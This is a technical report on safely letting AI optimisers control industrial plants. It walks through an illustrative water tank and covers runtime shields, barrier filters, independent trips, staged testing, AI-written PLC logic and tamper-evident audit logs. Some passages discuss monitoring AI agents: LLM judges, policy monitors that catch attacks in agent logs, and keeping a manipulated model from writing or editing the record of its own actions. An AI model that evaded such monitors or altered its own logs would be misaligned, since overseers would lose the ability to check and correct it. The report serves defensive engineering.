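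A shield checks each action against logical rules and a simplified model of the process, and blocks any action that could make a later violation unavoidable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) tested one on a simulated water tank that must never overflow or run dry. The inflow switch also had to stay in each position for at least three time steps, so the shield had to look ahead.

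Suppose the example tank had the same rule, with one-hour steps and a gain of 50 m³ an hour while filling. Once filling starts, the tank gains at least 150 m³, so with an upper limit of 850 m³, the shield would allow filling to start only at 700 m³ or below.

A control barrier function is a measure of the remaining safety margin. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, require that in every state x, at least one available command u satisfies this condition:

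ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

- x is the state of the process, here the volume of water in the tank.
- u is the command, here the inflow.
- h(x) is the margin, which is positive inside the safe range, zero at its edge and negative outside.
- ḣ(x, u) is the rate at which the margin changes under command u.
- α is a function that increases with the margin and is zero when the margin is zero. It sets how quickly the process may approach the edge.

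For the tank, the margin is 850 m³ minus the current volume. If α is half the margin per hour, the tank may gain at most half its remaining room each hour.

| Volume (illustrative) | Margin | Largest net gain | Largest inflow by day (100 m³/h drawn) | Largest inflow at night (40 m³/h drawn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 m³ | 150 m³ | 75 m³/h | 175 m³/h | 115 m³/h |
| 750 m³ | 100 m³ | 50 m³/h | 150 m³/h | 90 m³/h |
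| 800 m³ | 50 m³ | 25 m³/h | 125 m³/h | 65 m³/h |
| 850 m³ | 0 m³ | 0 m³/h | 100 m³/h | 40 m³/h |

A filter based on this condition changes the request as little as possible. If the optimiser requests 150 m³/h at 800 m³ during the day, the filter sends 125 m³/h. The tank fills more and more slowly as it approaches 850 m³. Under certain mathematical assumptions, Ames and colleagues prove that a process that starts inside the safe range and always satisfies the condition never leaves it. If noise or an error in the model pushes it out anyway, the same condition drives it back. At 860 m³, for example, the tank would have to lose at least 5 m³/h.

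### Why the trip stays separate

None of these methods replaces the trip. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 applies its approach to the process industries. Both rate safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). A SIL 1 function that acts only on demand may fail between once in 100 demands and once in 10, and each higher level reduces the allowed failure rate tenfold. A layer-of-protection study for a British physics experiment, described in *The liquid-hydrogen absorber for MICE* (2018), assigned SIL 1 to an interlock on the hydrogen system.

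IEC 61511 requires designers to separate the safety system from a control system that does not meet the standard. It also limits the credit for a safeguard in such a control system to a tenfold reduction in risk. A hazard study can therefore credit a runtime check on an ordinary industrial computer with stopping at most nine in ten harmful commands, even if the check stopped every one in testing. The software part of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults in safety functions at SIL 2 and above.

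Suppose the runtime check misses one harmful command in 10 and the trip fails one time in 100. If they fail independently, both fail one time in 1,000. But if both rely on the same level sensor, and that sensor is stuck one time in 200, both fail at least one time in 200, which is at least five times as often.

The trip also has to work without the authority check, because a refusal to close the inlet at 95% would let the tank overflow. If the trip needed permission and the authority service was down for one day a year, the trip would fail about once in 365 demands from this cause alone, raising its failure rate by more than a quarter. The increase would be larger if the same network fault both disabled the authority service and caused the overfill.

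A safety system can override the controller without relying on it. *Design, construction, and initial operation of a 30-ton Water-based Liquid scintillator detector* (2026) describes a liquid-handling plant at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the US, in which a PLC controls the process and a separate safety relay monitors it. The PLC's signals reach the equipment only through contacts in the relay. In an emergency, the contacts open and everything the PLC controls stops safely, whatever the PLC commands.

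Designs that integrate the control and safety systems have more connections to check. *Cyber LOPA* (2020) describes a test installation at Qatar University where the two systems exchange Modbus messages over the control network.

### When the check and the AI share a fault

Suppose the tank's level gauge sticks at 70% while the optimiser holds the inflow at 150 m³/h. If the runtime check reads the same gauge, it predicts 750 m³ after an hour every time and passes each command. A cap on the total gain does not help if the enforcement point calculates the gain from that gauge, because the result stays at zero. The tank would overflow after six hours without the trip, which has its own sensor.

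If the enforcement point calculates the gain from the inlet and outlet flow meters instead, the cap takes effect after two hours. Even if each meter is wrong by 5% in the less favourable direction, the calculated gain reaches 100 m³ after 2 hours and 40 minutes, when the tank actually holds about 833 m³. Imperfect meters are therefore more useful here than a second copy of the faulty reading.

*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that running several copies of a program offers little protection against a mistake in its design, and that different algorithms or types of sensor reduce this risk. A runtime check that uses the optimiser's own model of the tank would likewise repeat any error in that model.

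Using a language model to check its own proposals may have the same weakness. In *OperAItor*, a second call to the same model judged each proposal. With GPT-5 nano making repeated decisions, the plant stopped in 11 of 20 fault scenarios with the judge and 9 without. With Llama 3.2 3B, a smaller model from Meta, it stopped in 15 with the judge and 13 without. The judge made little or no difference with the other models. *OperAItor* suggests that the two calls may make related errors, but does not test this explanation.

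### What tests have shown

The full *OperAItor* experiment had 500 simulated runs with five validation setups. The fixed rules require each command to cite recorded evidence, name the hazard it addresses, suit the operating mode and follow the procedure. The model's own diagnosis does not count as evidence. Without an agent, 18 of the 20 scenarios ended in a plant stop, and the table shows how many did with one.

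| Model | No validation | Second LLM | Simulation | Fixed rules | Fixed rules and projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, decisions after new events | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

Rules and simulations helped most when the agent intervened repeatedly or used the weakest model. The researchers ran each combination only once, so a difference of one or two stops may be chance. They also paused the simulated plant during each decision, and their validation model was an exact copy of it. No real company has an exact model of its plant. In a separate test, the fixed rules blocked 12 of 20 proposals designed to be inadmissible.

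Tests on real equipment have mostly involved vehicles and robots. The Simplex design with several simple controllers kept a path-following robot safe while researchers injected faults. In *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026), a filter corrected a human driver's steering and acceleration. It slowed the car before turns and kept it on the track, but rarely intervened on straight sections.

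The best comparison for the tank is a system without AI. *Design and Verification of the JUNO Liquid Filling Control System* (2025) reports tests of conventional overfill protection on the tanks of a neutrino detector in China. When the liquid exceeded its upper limit, valves sent the surplus back to storage. The level gauges were accurate to within 0.2% of full scale, and after three minutes the control loop held a flow of 1,500 litres an hour to within 0.5%.

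At the example tank, such gauges would be wrong by at most 2 m³ instead of 20 and would raise the most cautious limit from 787 to 805 m³. These tests show that the instruments and filters can work on real hardware, but none involved a runtime check around an AI system in a working plant.

### How far a guarantee reaches

A mathematical guarantee covers only the process in the model, the sensor errors the engineers allowed for and the actions the controller may take. A large model error can make a filter useless. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a filter on six simulated tasks. The filter worked for a drone, but on two walking and running robots, where the model error was large, it never enforced the speed limit.

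A guarantee also fails if no permitted action is safe. At night, when consumers draw 40 m³/h, the barrier condition allows at most 40 m³/h of inflow once the tank holds 850 m³. The optimiser's grant does not let it set the inflow below 50 m³/h, so the tank would keep gaining 10 m³ an hour. The enforcement point therefore has to hand over to the conventional controller, which is allowed to close the inlet. *OperAItor* reports a similar problem in four scenarios with a loss of condenser cooling, where no single action it evaluated kept the plant inside its envelope. It did not test combinations of actions, which might have worked.

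*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that acts in the physical world, lists what a safety filter needs in practice: recent estimates of the process state, justified bounds on their error, a correction the equipment can carry out, and a fallback for when the calculation fails. An auditor can ask for evidence of each. At the tank, the evidence could be the age of the level reading, the gauge's calibration record, a test of the valve, and a record of the last handover to the conventional controller.

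A working filter can also hide a poor controller. *Who Earns the Safety?* (2026) points out that the results show no violations if the filter corrects every unsafe action the controller keeps proposing. Suppose the optimiser requests too much inflow 50 times a day and the filter reduces it each time. The tank level looks normal, but the optimiser would be dangerous if someone switched off the filter or loosened its limits. The company should count the corrections and investigate when the number rises.

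### Whether tight limits remove the benefit of AI

Supporters of AI control object that an envelope tight enough to be safe may leave the AI with nothing useful to do. Some results support this objection. In *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026), a strict check accepted only 35.7% of a learned controller's commands for a vehicle and 4.4% for a robot arm. In *OperAItor*, the fixed rules with Qwen3 8B led to one more plant stop than no validation and cost $26,000 more at the benchmark's assumed prices.

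But much of this loss came from the design of the check. The strict version for the vehicle and the arm also rejected commands that did not reduce a calculated cost enough. When the researchers let the tolerance vary with the situation, the check accepted 98.3% and 97.1% of the commands, and there were still no safety violations in the standard tests. Without a filter, violations occurred in 0.6 to 7% of runs.

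Filters can also interfere less if they consider later consequences. In *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026), such a filter reduced the average correction by about half compared with a conventional barrier filter in 100 collision-avoidance cases.

Training the AI together with its filter also helps. In the shielding experiment, learners found the best strategy for the water tank with or without a shield, but those with a shield found it much sooner. *FAITH* (2026) found that a controller trained without its filter performed worse because it had not adapted to the filter's corrections.

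At the example tank, the loss depends on how the company chooses its limits. Suppose electricity is cheap for eight hours a night and the optimiser could save the most money by storing an extra 400 m³ during those hours.

| Limits (illustrative) | Water the optimiser can store | Share of the possible saving |
|---|---|---|
| 400 to 850 m³ | 400 m³ | 100% |
| 400 to 787 m³, the most cautious limit above | 387 m³ | 97% |
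| 600 to 800 m³, chosen as a round number | 200 m³ | 50% |
| A net gain of 100 m³ without fresh approval | 100 m³ | 25% |

The limit that engineers derived from the response time reduces the saving by only 3%, even with the gauge error and the slow valve included. The arbitrary range reduces it by half. The cap on the total gain reduces it the most, because the optimiser would need three more approvals during the night to store the full amount. The operations manager could instead approve each night's filling plan in the evening, with its total of 400 m³ and an end time, and keep the 100 m³ cap for any gain outside the plan.

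## Testing the system before release and after every change

A runtime check can stop an optimiser's worst commands, but it does not show whether the optimiser is good enough to use. The waterworks must test that before the operations manager signs a grant, and again whenever the model, instruments or plant changes. All figures for the example tank are illustrative.

### Six steps from old data to live control

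The tests begin where a mistake does no harm. CISA and its partners recommend quick, simple tests first, then tests on more realistic equipment outside production, and only then tests on live equipment.

| Step at the tank (illustrative) | What it can reveal | What permits the next step | What sends the optimiser back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A year of recorded readings | Absurd or erratic commands, trouble with missing data | Every command lies between 50 and 150 m³/h, and engineers can explain large differences from the operators' choices | A command to fill a nearly full tank |
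| 2. A simulated tank | The effect of its commands, including in emergencies | In 1,000 varied runs, the tank stays between 400 and 850 m³ or the conventional controller takes over in time | One unexplained run outside the limits |
| 3. The real PLC and enforcement point, connected to a simulated tank | Wrong units, addresses or timing, and faults after a restart | Every permitted value arrives correctly and every forbidden one is refused | One wrong value in the PLC |
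| 4. Live readings, with commands logged but not sent | Noise, outages and conditions missing from the simulator | 30 days without a command that the runtime check would have refused | A refused command nobody can explain |
| 5. Advice to operators | Local knowledge that the optimiser lacks | 30 days in which no operator rejects advice as unsafe | Unsafe advice, even if the operator caught it |
| 6. Control between 90 and 110 m³/h on day shifts | How the real tank responds to the optimiser | 30 days without an emergency handover permit a wider range | A handover that the optimiser caused |

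Recorded data cannot show what would have happened with the optimiser in charge. If the operators held the flow at 100 m³/h one afternoon and the optimiser would have chosen 140, the historian contains only the levels that resulted from 100 m³/h.

A simulation can calculate the missing levels, but its accuracy depends on its model of the plant. Engineers should also simulate the faults of real instruments, such as noise and delay. In *State-Space Model-Enabled Reinforcement Learning for Magnetic Configuration Control on EXL-50U* (2026), researchers tested a controller for a fusion device in simulation before connecting it to the hardware. With ideal sensors, the controller held the vertical position to within 1 mm. When they added measurement noise and a 2-millisecond delay, the position oscillated moderately but stayed within safe limits.

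The third step finds mistakes in the connection between the AI and the equipment. Suppose the optimiser sends "140" in cubic metres an hour and the PLC reads it as litres a second. The PLC would then try to hold 504 cubic metres an hour. A test that simulates the PLC in software might miss this if the same engineer made the same assumption about units in both the optimiser and the simulation.

When the company logs the optimiser's live commands without sending them, the test can't show how the optimiser responds to the effects of its own commands. For example, it might raise the inflow, then cut it too far as the level rises. That cycle appears only in simulation or once the optimiser controls the valve.

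The advice stage brings in people who know the plant. The chemical company Evonik and the AI supplier Imubit began such a pilot in Singapore in April (Evonik and Imubit, 2026). The AI gives engineers and operators information about the life of a catalyst, and the companies will decide on any further use after reviewing the results. They are setting performance baselines during the pilot, which makes it harder to choose a flattering comparison afterwards. Operators' agreement with the AI is weaker evidence than a comparison with those baselines, since people often accept wrong advice from a system that is usually right.

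The narrow range in the last step gives people time. When consumers are drawing 100 m³/h, a tank that is 70% full takes 15 hours to reach 85% at an inflow of 110 m³/h, but three hours at 150 m³/h.

When engineers find a fault, they should return the optimiser to the step that ought to have caught it. If the mistake with the units appears only during live control, they have to correct the connection, add the missing test to step 3 and repeat everything after it.

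### The first long trials

Yokogawa (2022) reports that it and the chemical company JSR let AI control a distillation column in Japan for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Experienced operators had set the valves by hand because conventional control could not handle the column's sensitivity to sudden weather changes.

The project took 18 months and followed much the same order. The companies built a simulator from the plant's design data and trained the AI in it. They tested the AI on past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong. They then tested it on live readings and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. The AI controlled the valves only after these tests, with the existing interlocks in place and a plan for AI malfunctions. The companies say that the product met its standards and that the AI needed essentially no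 human intervention.

The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown. When it had covered almost a year, Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant's owner, by then called ENEOS Materials, would adopt the system permanently. The companies report 40% lower steam use and CO₂ emissions than under manual control. This figure covers the steam used to maintain the liquid level, and it does not show how the AI would compare with a better conventional controller.

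In 2016, an AI began recommending cooling settings for Google's data centres. This cut cooling energy by around 40%, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that operators found the recommendations took too much effort to carry out. Google then let the AI control the cooling directly, sending settings every five minutes.

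Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards. For example, the AI discards actions it assigns low confidence, the local control system checks the rest against its own limits, and operators can take over at any time. Google also confined the AI to a narrower operating range, accepting smaller savings. By Google's own figures, the improvement on past efficiency grew from 12% to about 30% over nine months as the AI learned from more data. The AI that achieved 30% therefore differed somewhat from the one Google first put in control.

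Google and DeepMind later tested reinforcement learning with Trane Technologies, which supplies building controls. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Mankowitz, 2022) reports energy savings of about 9% and 13% at two sites. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes these as live A/B tests against Trane's own controllers, at a university campus and a building with shops and apartments. Such a comparison is stronger than one with the previous year, when weather and occupancy may have differed. But the companies that built the system also helped to measure its performance, and the survey classes the work as two field experiments, not a lasting rollout. The survey also does not count Google's data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning.

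### Trials in 2025 and 2026

Most of the recent results also come from the companies involved. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant* describes how Yokogawa introduced its agents to one part of the gas-treatment unit at a time. The preliminary results include about 5% lower power use, as well as the savings in steam and amine.

In January 2026, the petrochemical company Borouge and Honeywell announced a successful test of autonomous operations at a live plant in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. WAM's *Borouge advances industry-first AI-powered autonomous operations* (2026) reports that the results "indicate the potential" for up to 20% more efficiency and 15% lower operating costs. These figures are projections, and the announcement doesn't include the length of the test or the method used to produce them.

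Counting correct warnings is not enough to test an advisory system either. BIC Magazine's *TotalEnergies pilots control room AI* reports that Honeywell's control-room assistant at TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, forecast five potential events an average of 12 minutes before the alarms. A buyer would also need to know how many events it missed and how often it gave false warnings. The 6% fall in steam use at Evonik Oxeno is based on more data, but Chemical Processing describes it as the change after the company introduced the dashboard in late 2024, so other changes at the plant might explain part of it.

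*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) analyses the most informative recent test, which had a disappointing result. The trial took place in the heating network of a research factory at the Technical University of Darmstadt. Every three minutes, the AI decided whether to run two gas-fired generators and a boiler, and whether to charge or discharge a heat store. If the temperature in a buffer tank left its permitted range, the PLC returned to its conventional rules.

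| Measure | Conventional, 90 simulated days | AI, 90 simulated days | Conventional, 3 real days | AI, 3 real days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall below the target temperature (°C) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |
| CO₂ (grams per kWh) | 266 | 242 | 280 | 276 |

In simulation, the AI did better than the conventional rules on all four measures. In the real factory, it ran stably but cost more and supplied heat less reliably than the rules did, even though the simulator had been calibrated with real data and came within 6% of the measured energy over two days.

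Three days are too few to show which controller is better, and the two real tests started from different conditions. The researchers were also testing their own group's controller, though no supplier was among the authors. Still, a company that had tested only in simulation would have expected to save 18% and might have paid more instead.

*Contraction Metric Based Safe Reinforcement Learning Force Control for a Hydraulic Actuator* (2026) found a similar gap on a smaller machine. On all but one test signal, a controller trained on the real actuator beat one trained only in simulation. The two performed about equally on the remaining signal. Training on the real machine is hard to justify if a bad experiment could flood a site.

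### How little a clean trial proves

Suppose an AI system fails at a constant average rate of r times an hour. The chance that it runs for n hours without a failure is e^(−rn). The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean trial would still happen 5% of the time:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = ln(20) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

| Operation without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 days (72 hours) | One every 24 hours |
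| 35 days (840 hours) | One every 280 hours |
| 1 year (8,760 hours) | One every 2,920 hours, or four months |
| 34 years (300,000 hours) | One every 100,000 hours |

A 35-day trial with no failures is therefore compatible with a failure about every 12 days. The true rate may be much lower, but the trial alone cannot show that. With one failure in those 840 hours, the upper limit on the failure rate would rise to one every 177 hours, or about every 7 days.

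The lowest rate of dangerous failures that IEC 61511 lets analysts assume for an ordinary control system is one in 100,000 hours, or about one in 11 years. Confirming even that rate through observation alone would take 34 years of operation without a dangerous failure. No plant will wait that long, and the model would be obsolete well before then.

The formula also holds only if the hours are independent and resemble later operation. A trial in January and February provides little evidence of how the system would perform in a summer heatwave. The longer run at ENEOS Materials was useful partly because outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C.

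Testing at several sites helps less if they all use the same model. Twenty tanks collect 175,200 hours in a year, which would lower the limit to one failure every 58,400 hours if the tanks failed independently. But an unusual public holiday could cause errors in all 20 optimisers on the same day, and the company would then have 20 records of one event.

It also has to define a failure before the trial starts. If only an overflow counts, the trial can miss many bad commands because the trip prevented the overflow. At the tank, any command that would have caused harm without the runtime check or the trip should count as a failure.

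### What simulation and independent protection add

A computer can simulate 300,000 hours (about 34 years) of the tank's operation in far less time. If every run is clean, the optimiser rarely fails in the simulator. But if the real inlet valve sticks once every 5,000 hours and the simulator does not model this fault, the company will not learn how the optimiser reacts to it, however many hours it simulates. Simulation is better at finding failures and rehearsing known emergencies than at proving how rarely failures happen.

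Independent protection can reduce the proof the company needs. The hazard study assumed one harmfully high command a year, a trip that fails one time in 100 and an alarm that fails one time in ten, which together give one overflow in 1,000 years. The optimiser has to run for three years without such a command to support the first assumption with 95% confidence. If the company had no trip or alarm, the optimiser would have to run for 3,000 years without one to support the same overflow rate.

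After one year with no harmful commands, the upper limits are three harmful commands a year and one overflow in about 333 years. The waterworks could keep the range narrow until it has more evidence, because the optimiser can send fewer dangerous commands within a narrow range.

This works only for independent safeguards that cover the hazard. For low commands, the company has to rely on the low-level alarm, the runtime check and better evidence about the optimiser.

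### When AI writes the control logic

Engineers have to test an AI-written program as well as the tool that wrote it. The waterworks should treat the program as a change to the plant and take it through six steps.

1. **Specification.** An engineer writes down what the logic must do, including which rule wins when two apply.
2. **Compilation.** Software translates the program into a form the PLC can run, which reveals errors such as misspelt names.
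3. **Formal verification.** A tool tries to prove that a property, such as "the setpoint never exceeds 150 m³/h", holds for every possible input in its model of the program.
4. **Review.** A second engineer reads the program and tests it on a simulated tank.
5. **Controlled download.** Two people approve this exact version, and an operator at the tank can control the flow by hand while the PLC loads it.
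6. **Rollback.** The engineers keep the old program and have already practised reloading it. They also restore stored values, since the PLC might otherwise keep a setpoint that the new program left behind.

Suppose the specification contains two rules, and the first has priority. If the level sensor is faulty, the PLC holds the inflow at 100 m³/h. If the level is below 40%, it sets the inflow to 150 m³/h. The AI writes the rules in that order, and the PLC executes them from top to bottom. The program compiles without an error, but when a broken sensor reads 0%, both rules apply, so the second overwrites the first and the PLC fills the tank at 150 m³/h.

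*SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same mistake in code for a simulated refinery. The code should have set the setpoint to 2,500 if a transmitter was faulty and to 500 if the flow was low, with the fault taking priority. One AI method wrote a program in which the low-flow value overwrote the fault value. The paper's own system, also called SemaPLC, at first produced 2,500 in both cases. A test that forced the flow low exposed this error, and the system corrected it.

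#### How often the programs work

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, gave eight language models 301 PLC programming tasks. They ran each program and a correct reference program on the same inputs and compared all outputs after every scan, the cycle in which a PLC reads its inputs, runs its logic and updates its outputs. On a first attempt, 84.9% of the programs compiled but only 74.6% behaved correctly throughout. The best model, GPT-5.5, reached 84.4% and the weakest 58.5%.

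Longer programs did much worse.

| Lines in the reference program | Compiled | Behaved correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 90.8% | 87.2% |
| 21–40 | 88.6% | 80.4% |
| 41–80 | 72.9% | 54.6% |
| More than 80 | 72.7% | 48.6% |

Some errors lasted only a few scans. For five of the models, Chen and colleagues examined 157 programs that ran but gave wrong outputs. Comparing only the final outputs would have missed 98 of them, and comparing outputs at every fifth scan would have missed 34. Such a brief error might not matter for the tank's slow inlet valve, but it could start a pump or release a latch.

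The researchers raised the success rate to 83.3% by having each model write five versions, repair compilation errors and use its own tests to choose one. Each model wrote the tests before the programs, but it could still misread the specification the same way both times. Even a correct result shows only that the program matched the reference in the chosen scenarios. Half the tasks had 15 scans or fewer, and the study used no physical equipment.

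Tu and colleagues, who include employees of the appliance maker Midea and its robotics company KUKA, used formal verification to check SemaPLC's programs on 117 tasks. Averaged across seven language models, 72.6% of the programs passed, compared with 63.9% for the best rival method. A pass required proof of at least 80% of a task's properties, so a program could pass while violating one property out of five. At the tank, that property might be the rule for a faulty sensor.

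In a separate check of delivered programs, the tool also could not settle any of the 174 properties of programs with timers. The tank's drain valve must stay open for ten minutes before filling, and this rule needs a timer, so engineers might have to rely on tests to check it.

Specifications can be wrong too, and proving that a program meets a faulty one does not show that it will run the plant correctly. Before the experiment, PLC engineers found defects in the checks for 43 of the 117 tasks, and the researchers eventually revised 53.

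Fitting code into an existing project was harder. In 65 such tasks, 89.4% of SemaPLC's programs compiled, but they scored 52.2 out of 100 for producing the same outputs as the reference. KUKA reports 45% less development time with the agent in its internal projects, but that figure does not measure the quality of the code.

In SemaPLC, any edit cancels all earlier test results, and the delivered file must match the one that last compiled. Every plant could adopt this rule, but the system's approval isn't sufficient by itself. When Chen and colleagues rebuilt SemaPLC with an older model, GPT-4o, it accepted 75 programs, of which six failed their tests. It also rejected 42 programs that passed.

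### Changes that end an approval

An approval covers the system the company tested, in the conditions it tested. The grant should therefore name the versions of the model, instructions and software, so the enforcement point can refuse commands from any other version.

| Change (illustrative) | What may be different | Repeat the tests from |
|---|---|---|
| A new or retrained model | Its response to the same readings | Step 1, recorded data |
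| An edited prompt or standing instruction | A language model's advice, although its files are the same | Step 1, recorded data |
| A new type of level sensor | Noise, delay and measuring range | Step 2, simulation |
| A new product or use, such as supplying a brewery | The pattern of demand | Step 2, simulation |
| A wider range, such as 30 to 200 m³/h | Commands and levels that nobody has tested | Step 2, simulation |
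| New logic in the PLC | The effect of an unchanged setpoint | Step 3, the real PLC |

Engineers may object that retesting after every change makes improvement too slow. If a one-line security fix requires months of tests, they might delay the fix or avoid reporting it. The waterworks can reduce the delay by running the new version on live readings alongside the old one, without sending the new version's commands. If the old version is too dangerous to keep using, the conventional controller can run the tank during testing. The company should also repeat the whole test sequence from time to time, because small changes may interact in ways that no single retest covered.

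Evidence is mixed on how well models work after a plant changes. Yokogawa says that the model at ENEOS Materials remained usable after modifications during a maintenance shutdown. Lademann and colleagues warn that new components or prices, and even gradual wear, may require a revised simulator and a retrained controller. Both can be true because plants and modifications differ. The company should not assume that the old model still works, although a retest may well show that it does.

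### Drift and the return to conventional control

An approval can also become outdated even if nobody deliberately changes anything. Pumps wear, towns grow and raw materials vary, so conditions gradually come to differ from those in the model's training data. Engineers use the term "drift" for the resulting loss of accuracy.

The waterworks can compare the optimiser's one-hour forecast of the tank's volume with the actual volume an hour later. Suppose single forecasts were wrong by up to 8 m³ during the trial, but the errors mostly cancelled out and the daily average error stayed within 2 m³. Consumers then begin to draw more water than the model expects, and the difference grows by 0.5 m³/h each month. After five months the forecasts are 2.5 m³ too high on average, which triggers an alarm set at 2 m³ for the daily average error, although no single forecast looks unusual.

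The comparison has to use the errors from the original trial. If the company recalculated the normal error every month, each month would differ from the last by only 0.5 m³ and the alarm would never sound.

Technicians should check the instruments after a drift alarm before retraining the model. A flow meter that reads low produces the same pattern as a faulty model, and retraining on its readings would build the error into the new version.

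The waterworks might use two rules for the return to non-AI control that CISA and its partners recommend. After a drift alarm, the optimiser would only give advice. If the runtime check had to correct three commands in a day, the conventional controller would take over the tank immediately.

Testing also has to cover the handover from the optimiser to the conventional controller. Once a month, an operator could disconnect the optimiser while the inflow is at 150 m³/h and confirm that the conventional controller takes over within a minute, without a jump in the flow. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, recommends letting an AI system only give advice at first, then expanding its authority in phases, with a tested way back to manual control.

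The system also needs a rule for returning control to the AI. In the Darmstadt factory, the AI resumed automatically when the temperature was back within its limits. That suits an experiment, but at the tank a faulty optimiser could push the level to 85%, be disconnected, be reconnected at 84% and repeat this all night. A person should find the cause before reconnecting the optimiser.

### NIST's planned profile

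NIST intends to publish guidance that would cover this kind of testing. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) outlines a profile that would adapt NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework to critical infrastructure such as plants and grids. The profile would address testing, evaluation, validation and verification, as well as predictable behaviour and safe failure. It would also help operators state their requirements to developers and suppliers.

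The profile was at an early stage when NIST last updated the project's page, on 7 April 2026. NIST's *Concept Note* page offered the outline and an invitation to join a community of interest, but no draft. An article ISACA published after May also mentions only the concept note. Suppliers therefore cannot yet truthfully claim to comply with the profile.

In the outline, Sheh and Stanley give the example of a plant-monitoring AI system that watches for conditions outside its "verified regions of validity". The waterworks could already record such a region for its optimiser, for instance tank levels from 40% to 85% and consumption from 40 to 150 m³/h. If a fire raised consumption to 300 m³/h, the enforcement point would switch the tank to the conventional controller, even if the optimiser's commands still looked reasonable.

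## Keeping records that let others reconstruct a decision

The insurers, regulators and auditors who investigate an incident usually weren't in the control room when it happened. They may arrive months later, after the operators have forgotten the details and the supplier has replaced the model. They depend on the audit record, the stored evidence that links a command to its provenance, authority and outcome. All figures for the example tank are illustrative.

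### What an entry has to contain

| Field | Question it answers | Example at the tank (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | What did the AI system receive? | Level 70% on the main gauge, inflow 100 m³/h |
| Model and configuration | Which versions and settings were in use, and who last changed them? | Optimiser 3.2 with the hash of its files, settings of 4 May |
| Instructions | What had people asked it to do? | Minimise pumping cost, keep the level between 40% and 85% |
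| Output | What did it decide or recommend? | Inflow 150 m³/h |
| Grant | Who had allowed this action, and within what limits? | Grant 17, from the operations manager |
| Approver | Which person agreed to this particular command? | Nobody, because the "adjust" class does not require it |
| Checks | Which checks did the command pass or fail, and on what readings? | Value: pass. Level: pass, 70% on the trip's sensor |
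| Command sent | What did the enforcement point send to the PLC? | Inflow setpoint 150 m³/h |
| Controller response | Did the PLC accept it? | Setpoint 150 stored one second later |
| Physical effect | What happened to the process? | Inflow 150 m³/h after 40 seconds, level 75% after an hour |

Each entry also needs a time, a sequence number and the identity of the AI system. The output and the command have separate fields because the runtime check may have reduced the value in between.

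CISA and its partners advise plants to give AI its own identity in the log, separate from the usual machine and user identifiers. The tank's optimiser might run on a server that also runs backup software, and log in with the account of the engineer who installed it. An entry that listed only the server or the engineer would not show whether the AI, another program or a person had changed the inflow.

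The July version of Morrison's Internet-Draft requires a record to identify the agent, its principal, the grant, any human approval, the asset and the time. Those items are enough to establish authority, but they leave out the readings, the model version and the effect on the process. A waterworks that kept nothing else could prove that the optimiser was allowed to set a flow of 150 m³/h, but not find out why it did.

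The log should include refused commands and the reason for each refusal. Otherwise, investigators could not tell from the log that an optimiser had 40 requests for 300 m³/h blocked in the week before an incident.

Existing logs of AI agents often lack the fields needed to reconstruct a decision. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes a study that ran stored agent logs through an automatic policy monitor. The logs rarely included approvals and never included times. The monitor caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs, because it could not distinguish approved actions from unapproved ones.

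Saving storage space is a weak reason to leave fields out. In the systems that Shah and Kathrotia describe, an entry containing identifiers, hashes and pointers to longer texts stored elsewhere takes about 500 bytes. If the optimiser sends a request every ten minutes, a year of these entries takes about 27 megabytes.

### Making later changes visible

Anyone with write access to an ordinary log file can edit it. A hash chain makes such edits visible by storing the hash of the previous entry in each new entry. If a technician changes the level in entry 5 from 70% to 84%, the hash of entry 5 no longer matches the hash stored in entry 6.

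The technician could recalculate entry 6 and everything after it, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. The waterworks can expose this by sending its latest hash to its auditor every hour. Rewriting older entries then produces a hash that differs from the auditor's copy. Someone could still rewrite the entries added since the last hourly hash, or delete them without breaking the chain.

Append-only storage also makes records harder to tamper with, because it accepts new entries but refuses changes and deletions. The AI system should have no access to it. The enforcement point and the PLC can write the entries instead, so that a faulty or manipulated model cannot write the record of its own actions. Shah and Kathrotia cite one hash-chained log for AI agents that detected edited, deleted and reordered entries in tests with artificial data, and added about 48 microseconds per event.

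An intact chain shows that nobody has altered the entries since the auditor received the hash, but not that they were true or complete when the software wrote them. The chain protects a stuck gauge's false 70% as well as it protects a correct reading. If somebody plugs a laptop into the PLC and sets the inflow to 300 m³/h, the enforcement point writes no entry.

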